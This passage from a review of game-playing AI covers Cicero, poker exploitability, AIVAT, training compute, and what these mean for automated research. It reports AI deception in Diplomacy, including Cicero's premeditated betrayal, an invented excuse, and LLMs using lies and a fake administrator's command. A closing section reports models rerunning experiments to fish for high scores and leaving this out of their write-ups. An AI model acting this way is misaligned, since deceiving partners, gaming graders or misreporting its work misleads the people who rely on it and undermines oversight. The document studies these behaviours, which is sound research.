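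Brown and colleagues tested the benefit of self-play by putting one copy of Cicero in games with six programs that imitated people. Cicero scored 32.0% with the value network from self-play and 25.8% with one trained only on human games. Self-play was therefore still useful in Diplomacy, as long as staying close to human play kept Cicero from inventing its own conventions.

### Throwing messages away

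The dialogue model made many mistakes, including contradictions and proposals for impossible moves. The team trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, and Cicero discarded a message if any classifier rated it too likely to be nonsense. In games with people, these classifiers rejected 53% of the messages the model produced.

Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely, since these probably contradicted the plan. A third estimated how each possible message would change the recipient's behavior, because telling an opponent about a planned attack would be honest but would hurt Cicero's position. When the estimated effects differed enough, the filter dropped the three worst of eight candidates. When experts preferred one of an accepted and a rejected message, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time.

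### The league of 2022

From August 19 to October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, with five minutes for each round of negotiation, and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

The players did not know that one of them was a program. One player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but nobody identified Cicero during play. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short turns helped hide its mistakes, and suggest that longer negotiations would be harder for it. The league is good evidence that Cicero could compete with strong players in fast games, but it doesn't show how much its messages contributed.

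### Was Cicero honest?

Cicero's developers wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and another developer said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes both claims. It defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth, so a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

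Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England trusted it, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero planned the betrayal before making the promise.

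Cicero's design allowed such cases. It used planning only to choose its orders for the current turn. A model that imitated people produced the later orders in an intent, so a promise about future turns did not commit the planner. Cicero also kept updating its plans, so it could truthfully announce a move and then drop it.

Park and colleagues also cite an exchange that followed a ten-minute outage of Cicero's servers. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This false reply was probably an imitation of human chat rather than a strategy, since intents contain only moves. The team had tried to block invented personal details with a list of about 100 words and phrases.

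These examples show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but not how often. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured this in 24 new games, using software that compared the moves players promised with the orders they gave:

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.8% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% |
| People to people | 1.5% |

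The figures are rough. In a check of the software, only about half the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. It also could not detect a false promise of alliance that didn't mention a specific move. Still, the figures support "largely honest" if the standard is how Diplomacy players normally behave. "Never intentionally backstab" is harder to defend, because Cicero chose whatever orders seemed best for itself each turn, even if that meant attacking an ally.

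People suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor judges, since only five messages between people were both intended as lies and recognized as lies. They also sent Cicero 273 of the 318 lies they admitted to, more than its share of their messages.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's value function in a tool that warns players when a proposal is likely to be deceptive.

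### Talk or tactics?

Cicero won 20 of these 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But each game had only two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Twenty wins is still clearly better than that, but less impressive than it first sounds.

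To measure the effect of communication separately from tactics, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the copies that could send messages used ordinary language, some could write only about moves, and others sent random messages from old games. The best kind of communication added 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

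This shows that messages barely matter between copies of Cicero, but people may respond differently. Brown and colleagues had found that programs imitating people were much friendlier to a player who sent many messages, so silent programs did poorly among them, even with excellent tactics. The content of the messages hardly mattered. Removing intents or filters did no harm, because it let Cicero send more messages. Brown and colleagues think the imitating programs learned a misleading pattern from the human data, where friendly players also tend to talk a lot.

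The games with people give more direct evidence, because people entered their planned orders before each negotiation and Wongkamjan and colleagues could see when a suggestion changed their plans. People adopted 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions and 21.1% of those from other people. These players knew that programs were present and became fairly good at identifying them, which may have made Cicero less persuasive than it was in the league.

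In the league, Cicero's final orders included more effective support between players than the orders it had planned before any conversation. Talking therefore helped it coordinate, although pairs of people still coordinated better. The evidence suggests that Cicero won mainly through tactics, with some help from its messages. Neither team ran a silent Cicero in the same league, which would have tested this more directly.

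### Language models at the board

Later language models can play full Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 did best. But between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. The opponents were weak, so the results do not show how these models would compare with Cicero or people.

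Prompts that strongly encouraged attacking improved Devstral-Small's record as France from 3 wins in 10 games to 9. In a separate test, models had to win over hostile players controlled by another small model, Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reasoned arguments. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these but improved relations more than twice as much.

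Negotiation did not always help the stronger model. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on Duffy and colleagues' scale, but with messages the difference was only 0.65 and could easily have been due to chance. They suggest that good relations may have made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play Diplomacy without messages. Their program chooses orders for one unit at a time instead of choosing among all possible combinations at once. In a population of programs that all played without search, it scored 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero. They estimate that it needed 1.5% as much game data as Cicero, not counting the text the language model had already learned from.

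DipLLM still relied on human games. Its training data came from an older program that had learned to imitate people, with piKL improving that program's play while using it as the anchor. Xu and colleagues suggest self-play as a more scalable source of data for future work.

Some language-model projects have moved in that direction. Duffy and colleagues mention Richelieu, a 2024 program that improved through self-play. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how language models' behavior changes as they train on Diplomacy with other agents. Two of its hypotheses are that the models increasingly propose peace or demilitarized zones just before attacking, and that they learn to build alliances by pointing to a common enemy. These hypotheses concern what the models write, so they don't show how well the models would play with people. The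 models start out knowing English, but their habits could still drift away from human play during training, as those of DORA's human-initialized version did.

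## Win rate and exploitability as measures of strength

Most of the evidence for these programs' strength comes from matches. A match measures how a program does against the opponents it met, but in a game with hidden information, a program can do well against those opponents with a policy that someone else could easily beat. Exploitability, which is how much a policy loses to its best response, takes every possible opponent into account. Nobody can calculate it for a game as large as no-limit hold'em, so researchers look for lower bounds or invite people to find weaknesses.

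### Why a match can miss a bad policy

Moravčík and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show how win rate can mislead. One player chooses rock 98% of the time and paper and scissors 1% each. An equilibrium player, who picks each move a third of the time, ties with this player on average, so a match between them would make them look equally good. But nobody can beat the equilibrium player in the long run, while anyone who always plays paper wins an average of 0.97 points a game against the player who favors rock.

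In poker, too, a program's results against other programs can be a poor guide to its exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained an untuned policy-gradient program on Leduc, a poker game with a six-card deck. The program lost 0.72 chips a hand to a near-equilibrium policy, but a best response would have won about 2.4 against it. Random play was no more exploitable. In limit hold'em, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, Moravčík and colleagues report no discernible relationship between it and programs' results against each other.

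Researchers therefore often use different measures for different games. For example, *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) uses ratings from matches for games where everything is visible, and exact exploitability for small games with hidden information.

### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a test for no-limit hold'em programs called local best response (LBR). LBR plays ordinary hands against the program being tested, but it has access to that program's policy, so it can use Bayes' rule after every action to compute the exact probability of each hand the program may hold. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value, assuming that nobody will bet again.

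If there is no earlier bet to match, the value of betting *b* chips into a pot of *P* is

*U*(*b*) = *fP* + (1 − *f*)[*w*(*P* + *b*) − (1 − *w*)*b*]

where *f* is the probability that the opponent folds and *w* is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, and a bet of 100 would make the opponent fold 60% of the time but leave LBR with only a 20% chance against the rest. The bet is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44 chips. If LBR would win 40% of the time by checking, checking is worth 40 chips, so it bluffs.

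LBR plays by the rules, so it can't win more on average than a best response, and its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. That bound can be loose. Against a program that always calls, the best plan is to wait for all the shared cards and then go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR earned only 34 because it went all-in as soon as its chances passed one half. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third betting round, it earned 49.

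Moravčík and colleagues later ran LBR against DeepStack and compared the results with those for three programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. A positive number is what LBR won, with a 95% confidence interval:

| Program (mbb/g) | LBR only folds or calls | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 ± 56 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,675 ± 152 |
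| Slumbot (2016) | 522 ± 50 | 4,020 ± 115 | 3,763 ± 104 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 ± 47 | 2,597 ± 140 | 3,302 ± 122 |
| Folding every hand | 250 | 750 | 750 |
| Full Cards | −424 ± 37 | −536 ± 87 | 2,403 ± 87 |
| DeepStack | −428 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 | −775 ± 255 |

At LBR's best setting, each of the three competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/g, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Most of the loss came from card abstraction. Rounding bets can't explain it, because LBR won thousands of mbb/g with bet sizes that the programs had almost certainly planned for.

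Slumbot had beaten Act1 by no more than 20 mbb/g in direct play. Under LBR, Slumbot's largest loss was 4,020 and Act1's was 3,302, a difference of 718. (Moravčík and colleagues put the difference at 1,300 in their text, which doesn't match these maxima.) Act1 therefore looks less exploitable, but these losses are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they can't prove it.

These results also mean that a program could beat Slumbot without being close to equilibrium, because it needs to win only a small part of what Slumbot can lose. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g, the largest margin among the research programs, but LBR won more than 20 times as much. The rebuilt copy of DeepStack even lost narrowly to Slumbot, although LBR could not beat the original DeepStack.

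### Why DeepStack may still be exploitable

LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting, including one that allowed bets only in the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its value network. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the large weaknesses of the competition programs. But LBR looks only one action ahead, so it could miss a weakness that takes a series of bets to exploit.

A program that beats LBR may still have a small weakness or a very large one, as Lisý and Bowling's tests of Full Cards show. Full Cards distinguishes every hand, but its strategy covers only pot-sized and all-in bets. When limited to those bets, LBR lost 536 mbb/g, although a full best response with the same bets would have won 90. When allowed other bet sizes, LBR won 2,403.

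Timbers and colleagues replaced LBR's poker-specific rules with learning. Once one player's policy is fixed, finding the best reply is a single-player problem, so they trained an AlphaZero-like program to solve it. In a no-limit game with few bet sizes, it found 99% of the exploitability of random play, compared with 65% for LBR. Against a program that always calls, it found only 69%, while LBR found 99%. Like LBR's, its result is only a lower bound on exploitability. But the method also works outside poker, and it learned to exploit a chess program that they had trained by AlphaZero's method.

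They also point out that a strong chess program with one losing line that an opponent can always force is as exploitable as a program that resigns every game. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs.

*VGC-Bench* (2025) found a similar gap between strength and exploitability in two-player Pokémon battles. Its best program won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But exploiters trained for 3 million steps against the top-rated program in each of four categories won nearly every game. Strong human players also learned to beat the best program after enough games.

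### Removing luck with AIVAT

Even a plain win rate is hard to measure in poker, because luck can hide a large difference in skill over tens of thousands of hands. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced the correction that the DeepStack and Pluribus studies used. It needs a function *u* that estimates the value of each situation:

corrected result = actual result + Σ (average *u* before the event − *u* after it)

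The sum covers every random event whose probabilities are known. Suppose a player is equally likely to receive a strong hand or a weak one, and *u* assigns them values of +300 and −300 chips, which average 0. If the player gets the strong hand and wins 500 chips, the corrected result is 500 + (0 − 300) = 200. With the weak hand, the correction would add 300 chips.

The corrections average to zero whether or not *u* is accurate, so they don't favor either side, though a poor estimate removes less luck. AIVAT corrects for the program's own random choices in the same way. It can also average over the other hands the program could have held. This doesn't require knowing the human's policy, because the human can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same whichever hand it held.

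In Burch and colleagues' tests on no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%, even with a crude value function. In the DeepStack study, which used DeepStack's own network to estimate the values, AIVAT reduced it by 85%. Without AIVAT, that study would have needed about 44 times as many hands to reach the same precision.

Correcting for luck can determine a study's conclusion. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Pluribus finished its main experiment with fewer chips than it started with. Its win rate of 47.7 mbb/g appears only after the correction.

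Kim and Sandholm show how someone could misuse AIVAT. They applied a simpler version, which corrects only for the cards, to the published Pluribus hands and adjusted the value function after seeing the results. One value function made all 14 players, including Pluribus, appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other value functions, they could make the same player appear to have won or to have lost, both with overwhelming statistical significance. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased requires that the value function be chosen before anyone sees the data. Kim and Sandholm say the original Pluribus results were correct.

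Giving less weight to hands where the value function is uncertain reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but it can introduce some bias.

### Language models at the poker table

Tests of language models have mostly measured how well they play against a strong opponent or a known solution. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared models' decisions in poker situations with the known solutions and found that all the models fell short of optimal play. Further training on such situations helped, but games against GPT-4 showed the limits of learning from solutions alone.

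In March 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, using AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb/g, while the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160, with a standard deviation of 30. That is a large improvement in under three years, though GPT-5.3 still misread the suits of its own cards in about 2% of hands. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models can play expert-level poker without extra training or a solver.

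The benchmark's opponent plays close to equilibrium and never adapts. The test therefore penalizes actions that lose money against perfect play but, like the rock-paper-scissors match, does not penalize good actions chosen too often or too rarely. GPT-5.3, for example, reraised an opening raise only with one of the very best hands. An opponent who noticed this could fold all but its own very best hands to the reraise. An adaptive opponent could therefore probably win more than 160 mbb/g.

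### Letting the public look for exploits

Dota 2 has no equivalent of LBR, so OpenAI asked people to find OpenAI Five's weaknesses. OpenAI (2019) said it knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one program, but did not know whether they could also beat OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues report that in Arena, a four-day public event, OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games to 29 of them.

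OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate counts abandoned games as wins, and 3,140 of its 7,215 wins were abandoned games. People often quit when they were losing, sometimes right after the heroes had been chosen. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

The best team's record is better evidence of exploitability than an average over thousands of teams, which is still a win rate. One team won ten games in a row, which would be practically impossible with a 1% chance of winning each game. ONE Esports attributes the streak to split-pushing, or attacking buildings in different parts of the map at once instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. OpenAI Five couldn't adapt because its learning was switched off during the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes.

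GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that, according to OpenAI's Greg Brockman, nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that works against hand-programmed bots. Very few teams won even twice in a row, which fits his claim. But one team's ten-game winning streak suggests that a skilled team could beat OpenAI Five reliably, and the four days of matches gave others little time to copy the strategy.

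AlphaStar's anonymous accounts made this kind of repeated attack difficult. But after the first 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games, and DeepMind began switching accounts regularly, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. AI researcher Dave Churchill told the magazine that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. According to *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people could also find ways to consistently beat leading Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft programs.

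*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) evaluates StarCraft programs with a substitute for exploitability that takes less computation. The measure is based on a program's lowest win rate against any opponent in a fixed set, so it would match exploitability only if the set included every possible strategy.

### When the other players are partners

Exploitability has a formula for any number of players, which *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

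*e*(π) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [max *u*ᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(π)]

Here *N* is the number of players, and each term is the most player *i* could gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. The total is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, a total of zero also means that each policy is safe against any opponent. In other games, it describes the policies only as a group. In the driving game, for example, the total is zero for two programs that both keep left and for two that both keep right, but a program from one pair would collide with a program from the other.

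Judging each policy by its worst possible partner doesn't solve the problem. A driver who picks a side by coin flip matches the other driver half the time, whatever the other does, and so averages 0.5 points. A driver who always keeps right would score 0 with a partner who always keeps left. The coin-flipper is therefore better by this standard, even though it would score half as much as the driver who keeps right among people who drive on the right. Cross-play, or games with the intended human partners, would reveal the difference.

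*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), which introduced SearchBot, reports two tests of the program's exploitability. Its developers trained another program to exploit six copies of SearchBot, and they had experts play repeatedly against six copies. These tests measure how much one outsider can gain against six SearchBots, but not how well one SearchBot plays against six people. The paper calls performance among human players the most important measure, and includes exploitability because people may change how they play once they know the program.

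## How much simulated experience each system used

Someone who plays a game for 40 hours a week gets about 20,000 hours of practice in ten years. By the time OpenAI Five beat the world champions, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to OpenAI. That is about 394 million hours, or some 20,000 careers of 20,000 hours each. (One network controls all ten heroes in most training games, so the total would be larger still if each hero's time counted separately.)

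Other teams reported their totals in games, solved situations or computing time. In the table below, a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour, a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks, and a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Program | Experience | Computation or cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 44 million games | 9 hours, with 5,000 TPUs generating games |
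| Libratus | Poker hands sampled by CFR | About 15 million core-hours |
| DeepStack | 11 million solved situations | Over 175 core-years (1.5 million core-hours) for 10 million of them |
| Pluribus | Poker hands sampled by CFR | 12,400 core-hours, about $144 |
| ReBeL | Self-play hands, with repeated searches | Up to 1,024 GPUs generating hands |
| Student of Games | 1 million to 17 million training steps, depending on the game | About the same TPU resources as an AlphaZero run with 3,500 TPUs |
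| AlphaStar (January 2019) | Up to 200 years per agent | 14 days on 16 TPUs per agent |
| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | 163 million games | 16 GPUs for a week, a few thousand dollars |

AlphaZero needed far more computation for Go than for chess. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), Go took roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, partly because every long game had to start from an empty board. The AlphaStar figures come from DeepMind's first announcement. The final version trained for 44 days, so its agents probably played considerably more than those figures indicate.

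### Why the totals are hard to compare

Years of play are a natural unit for Dota 2, which runs in real time, but not for Stratego. Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos's 163 million games contained 208 billion steps, each roughly one move. The main Stratego website gives players three free seconds per move. At that pace, people would need almost 20,000 years to play those games, nearly half of OpenAI Five's 45,000 years. But OpenAI Five makes 7.5 decisions per second for each hero, so its total contains about 11 trillion decision points, more than 50 times the number of moves in Ataraxos's games.

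A solved poker situation doesn't correspond to any number of hands played. Solving each of DeepStack's 10 million turn situations took about nine core-minutes.

The computing figures are also in different units. An hour on one of AlphaZero's TPUs isn't equivalent to an hour on one of Ataraxos's much newer GPUs, and neither converts directly into core-hours.

Totals for a final training run also leave out the experiments that led to it. Straka and colleagues report that the final run for their Generals.io program took 672 GPU-hours, while the other experiments in their paper took 2,878.

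### Why OpenAI Five needed fresh games

Berner and colleagues tested whether a program could get by with less play if it learned from each sample several times. In small runs covering about the first week of training, using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times sometimes kept the program from becoming competent at all. The final system therefore used each sample about once.

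Speed was measured in training steps, which makes reusing samples look worse than it would if the aim were to reduce the amount of simulated play. If a program uses each sample twice, each step needs half as much new play, but taking twice as many steps cancels the saving. With three uses and the same slowdown, the program would need a third less play but still twice as many steps.

Old data also slowed learning. Some machines played the games and periodically downloaded the latest version of the network, while others kept training it. Data about eight versions old, a matter of minutes, was enough to slow learning significantly. Early in the project, the machines playing the games sent their data only after a complete game, which could take two hours. By then the network had been updated thousands of times, and learning from the data was often useless or harmful. The final system sent data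 after every 34 seconds of play.

OpenAI Five's policy-gradient method helps explain this. It scores an action by its result, which also depends on what both sides did afterwards, and in self-play both sides keep changing. An old result may therefore reflect an opponent the program no longer faces and later moves it would no longer make. Training on the same sample repeatedly can also make the network fit that sample's accidental details.

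DeepStack's training examples never went out of date, because the value of a solved poker situation depends on the rules and the players' ranges, not on how well the program currently plays.

AlphaZero's method falls somewhere in between. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a program of this kind on each new position about four times. The search's choices and the game's result can both remain useful training targets after the network has improved. Braun still limited the store to 600,000 positions at first, so that new games would quickly replace the weakest early ones, and later let it grow towards 20 million.

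### Rerun

Much of OpenAI Five's computation went into training while the game and the program were still changing. OpenAI later trained another network, Rerun, from scratch, without the "surgery" used to adapt the original to those changes. Rerun took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, compared with ten months and 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days for the original. It won over 98% of its games against the original and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

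OpenAI could therefore have avoided about four fifths of the original computation if it had known the final setup from the start. Changes to Dota 2 account for only part of this difference, because Rerun also began with the final network design and with training settings that the team had worked out during the longer run.

Even Rerun needed an enormous amount of play. If play rose in proportion to computation, it used roughly 9,000 years.

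Part of that experience went toward finishing sooner. Rerun processed about 983,000 time steps in each batch, the set of data behind a single update to the network. In tests, Berner and colleagues found that a batch of this size reached a given skill level in about 2.5 times fewer updates than a batch an eighth as large, but used about three times as much play. They estimate that Rerun would have taken at least five months with the smaller batch. The tests covered only early training, and the team suspects that large batches waste less play later.

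### What reduced the need for play

A program that searches during play can get more out of a weaker network. Schmid and colleagues point out that programs without search have to learn everything in training, which usually takes longer and requires a larger network. Braun's chess program shows how much search can add after training has ended:

| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
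| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

All five ratings belong to the same network, so the improvement of almost 1,600 points required no further games. But AlphaZero's method needs fewer training games partly because its search uses more computation in each one. Braun's 3.25 million games involved an estimated 100 billion simulations, or about 30,000 per game.

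Solving parts of a poker game exactly provides more information than playing hands. Playing a hand gives one noisy result for the private cards the two players hold, while each situation that Moravčík and colleagues solved for DeepStack gave accurate values for every possible private hand. No one has a comparable solver for StarCraft II or Dota 2.

ReBeL learned from situations it solved during self-play. Brown and colleagues found that generating this data was the slowest part of training. They used up to 128 machines with eight GPUs each to generate it and one machine to learn from it.

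AlphaStar needed less practice because it started from human games. At about ten minutes each, its 971,000 replays contain some 18 years of StarCraft II, less than a tenth of the 200 years a single agent in the January 2019 league could play. Even so, imitation alone made the final version's starting networks better than most human players. But the difference between AlphaStar's 200 years per agent and OpenAI Five's 45,000 years can't be attributed to human data, because the games differ and AlphaStar trained many agents.

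### Libratus and Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm estimated that Pluribus's blueprint cost about $144 to compute, based on what cloud providers charged for spare capacity in 2019. Pluribus used 12,400 core-hours, while Carnegie Mellon University reports that developing Libratus's strategies took about 15 million, roughly 1,200 times as many. Pluribus also needed only 28 cores during play, compared with about 1,400 for Libratus, even though Pluribus played against five opponents instead of one.

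The main reason is probably that Pluribus could stop a search before the end of the hand. It therefore depended on its blueprint for less of the hand than Libratus did, so a much coarser blueprint was enough. Linear CFR probably helped too.

The ratio of 1,200 overstates how much less computation Pluribus's blueprint took, because Libratus's total appears to include other work on its strategies. Nobody has measured how exploitable Pluribus is, so the two blueprints may also differ in quality.

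### Cheaper self-play in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent saving is in Stratego, because the systems being compared played the same game. Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos became a stronger player than DeepNash with about 1/500 of the computing cost, 1/30 of the games and 1/100 of the training examples. The cost fell much more than the number of games, so faster simulation and newer hardware must account for a large part of the saving. But Ataraxos also learned more from each game, since it needed far fewer of them. The same general method set a new record in two-player Hanabi with about 1/100 of the computation used for the previous record.

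Straka and colleagues' Generals.io program played about 40 billion turns in training. People play at half a second per turn, so that is some 630 years of play, about a seventieth of OpenAI Five's total, though Generals.io is a much simpler game. Their simulator can run more than 40 million turns per second on one GPU, so simulating play took very little compute.

Both teams also discarded most of their programs' play instead of training on it. Many moves come when a game is already decided, so the result is weak evidence of whether the move was good. Straka and colleagues kept only the quarter of samples whose results differed most from the value function's predictions. In a test, keeping a quarter, half or three quarters of the samples left programs 150 to 250 Elo points stronger after 24 hours than keeping all of them. Most of that gain came from faster training steps, since programs learned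 about equally well from a given amount of play with or without filtering. Sokota and colleagues found that filtering also reduced the amount of play needed, but they don't yet know why.

Braun's chess program trained on 3.25 million games, about a fourteenth of AlphaZero's 44 million, in two and a half days on eight GPUs. Its best rating, 3,251, comes from games against limited versions of the chess engine Stockfish. AlphaZero has no rating on that scale, so these figures don't show how much play it would take to match AlphaZero.

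About half of Braun's games began from positions with promising unexplored moves, saved from earlier games. This avoids replaying the same openings to reach a useful position. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* reports that an earlier method of this kind, Go-Exploit, learned more from each sample and played better than AlphaZero in Connect Four and on a small Go board. Braun changed too many things at once to show how much the saved positions contributed.

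## Which of these changes research would also require

Every program described so far learned from games that it could replay at will, with rules that determined the winner. A few kinds of research offer nearly the same conditions. Mathematics has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a computer can check a formal proof. AI has also advanced furthest in mathematics. Hall and Myers (2026) write in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that it is solving extremely complex open problems at a remarkable rate. Tabarrok (2026) quotes a similar result from theoretical physics in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of 50 unpublished research-level problems at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day.

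Those tests begin after someone has picked a question and made sure its answer can be checked. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste more broadly, as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Most research also lacks some of the conveniences of chess and Go, though not always the same ones that poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy lack.

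### Nature does not bluff

Research is full of hidden information, but a law of nature doesn't change in response to how someone investigates it. Suppose a fair die picks the opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors with double stakes on scissors. Always choosing rock keeps winning on average, because a die can't notice the pattern and switch to paper. The player has no reason to mix moves, so CFR and safe re-solving would protect against a danger that doesn't exist. (Researchers do randomize, for example when they assign patients to treatments, but they do it to keep their own choices from distorting the comparison.)

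Tracking beliefs is still useful in research. DeepStack updated the probability of each hand it might be holding, and a researcher can do the same with competing explanations. Suppose a new training method has a 20% chance of being a real improvement. A test run shows a gain that would appear 90% of the time if the method works and 30% of the time by luck if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method works rises to 43%. A second, independent run with the same result raises it to 69%. A single good run is therefore weak evidence and is often worth repeating.

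Jaffe and Sherburn found that models handle this kind of uncertainty worse than experts do. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

### Graders can be fooled

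Other people do respond to a researcher's choices, and their judgments can be exploited. Rivals race for the same discovery, authors try to persuade reviewers, and training pushes a program toward whatever its grader scores highly.

Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch AI, a research group, gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training language models. Neither made much progress, and both began repeating nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, but the transcripts show that both models recognized the reruns would inflate their scores.

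Choosing the best of several runs can produce a convincing gain by luck alone. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above its true average.

The mathematics of poker applies to this problem. Suppose an author gains 1 point from an inflated claim that nobody checks and loses 4 if somebody does. If a reviewer checks each claim with probability *q*, inflating a claim earns (1 − *q*) − 4*q* points on average, which is zero when *q* is 20%. Checking a fifth of the claims therefore removes the incentive. The selection has to be random, because an author who knows which claims will be checked can inflate the rest.

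AlphaStar's exploiters also have a counterpart in research, where Jaffe and Sherburn had both people and AI models try to break their tasks before using them. During the tests they hid the final scores from the models, used monitors to enforce the rules, and had an AI auditor examine every run for cheating. They manually confirmed every violation it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the newest models, which Jaffe and Sherburn attribute partly to careful task design. It is therefore possible to build graders that are hard to fool, at least for tasks with a numerical score.

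### Rewards that come before the result

A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes, but the importance of a scientific result may take decades to become clear. Training a program to do research would probably require earlier rewards, such as benchmark scores, accepted papers or citations. These resemble OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers, and they bring the same risk that a program will learn to collect them without getting closer to the real goal. OpenAI could compare the shaped reward with wins and losses, but nobody has a comparable record of which citations went to work that mattered.

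Peer review has limits as a reward. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from Nature, says that AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, wrote three papers for review at a conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that peer review is an unreliable measure of quality, especially in AI research.

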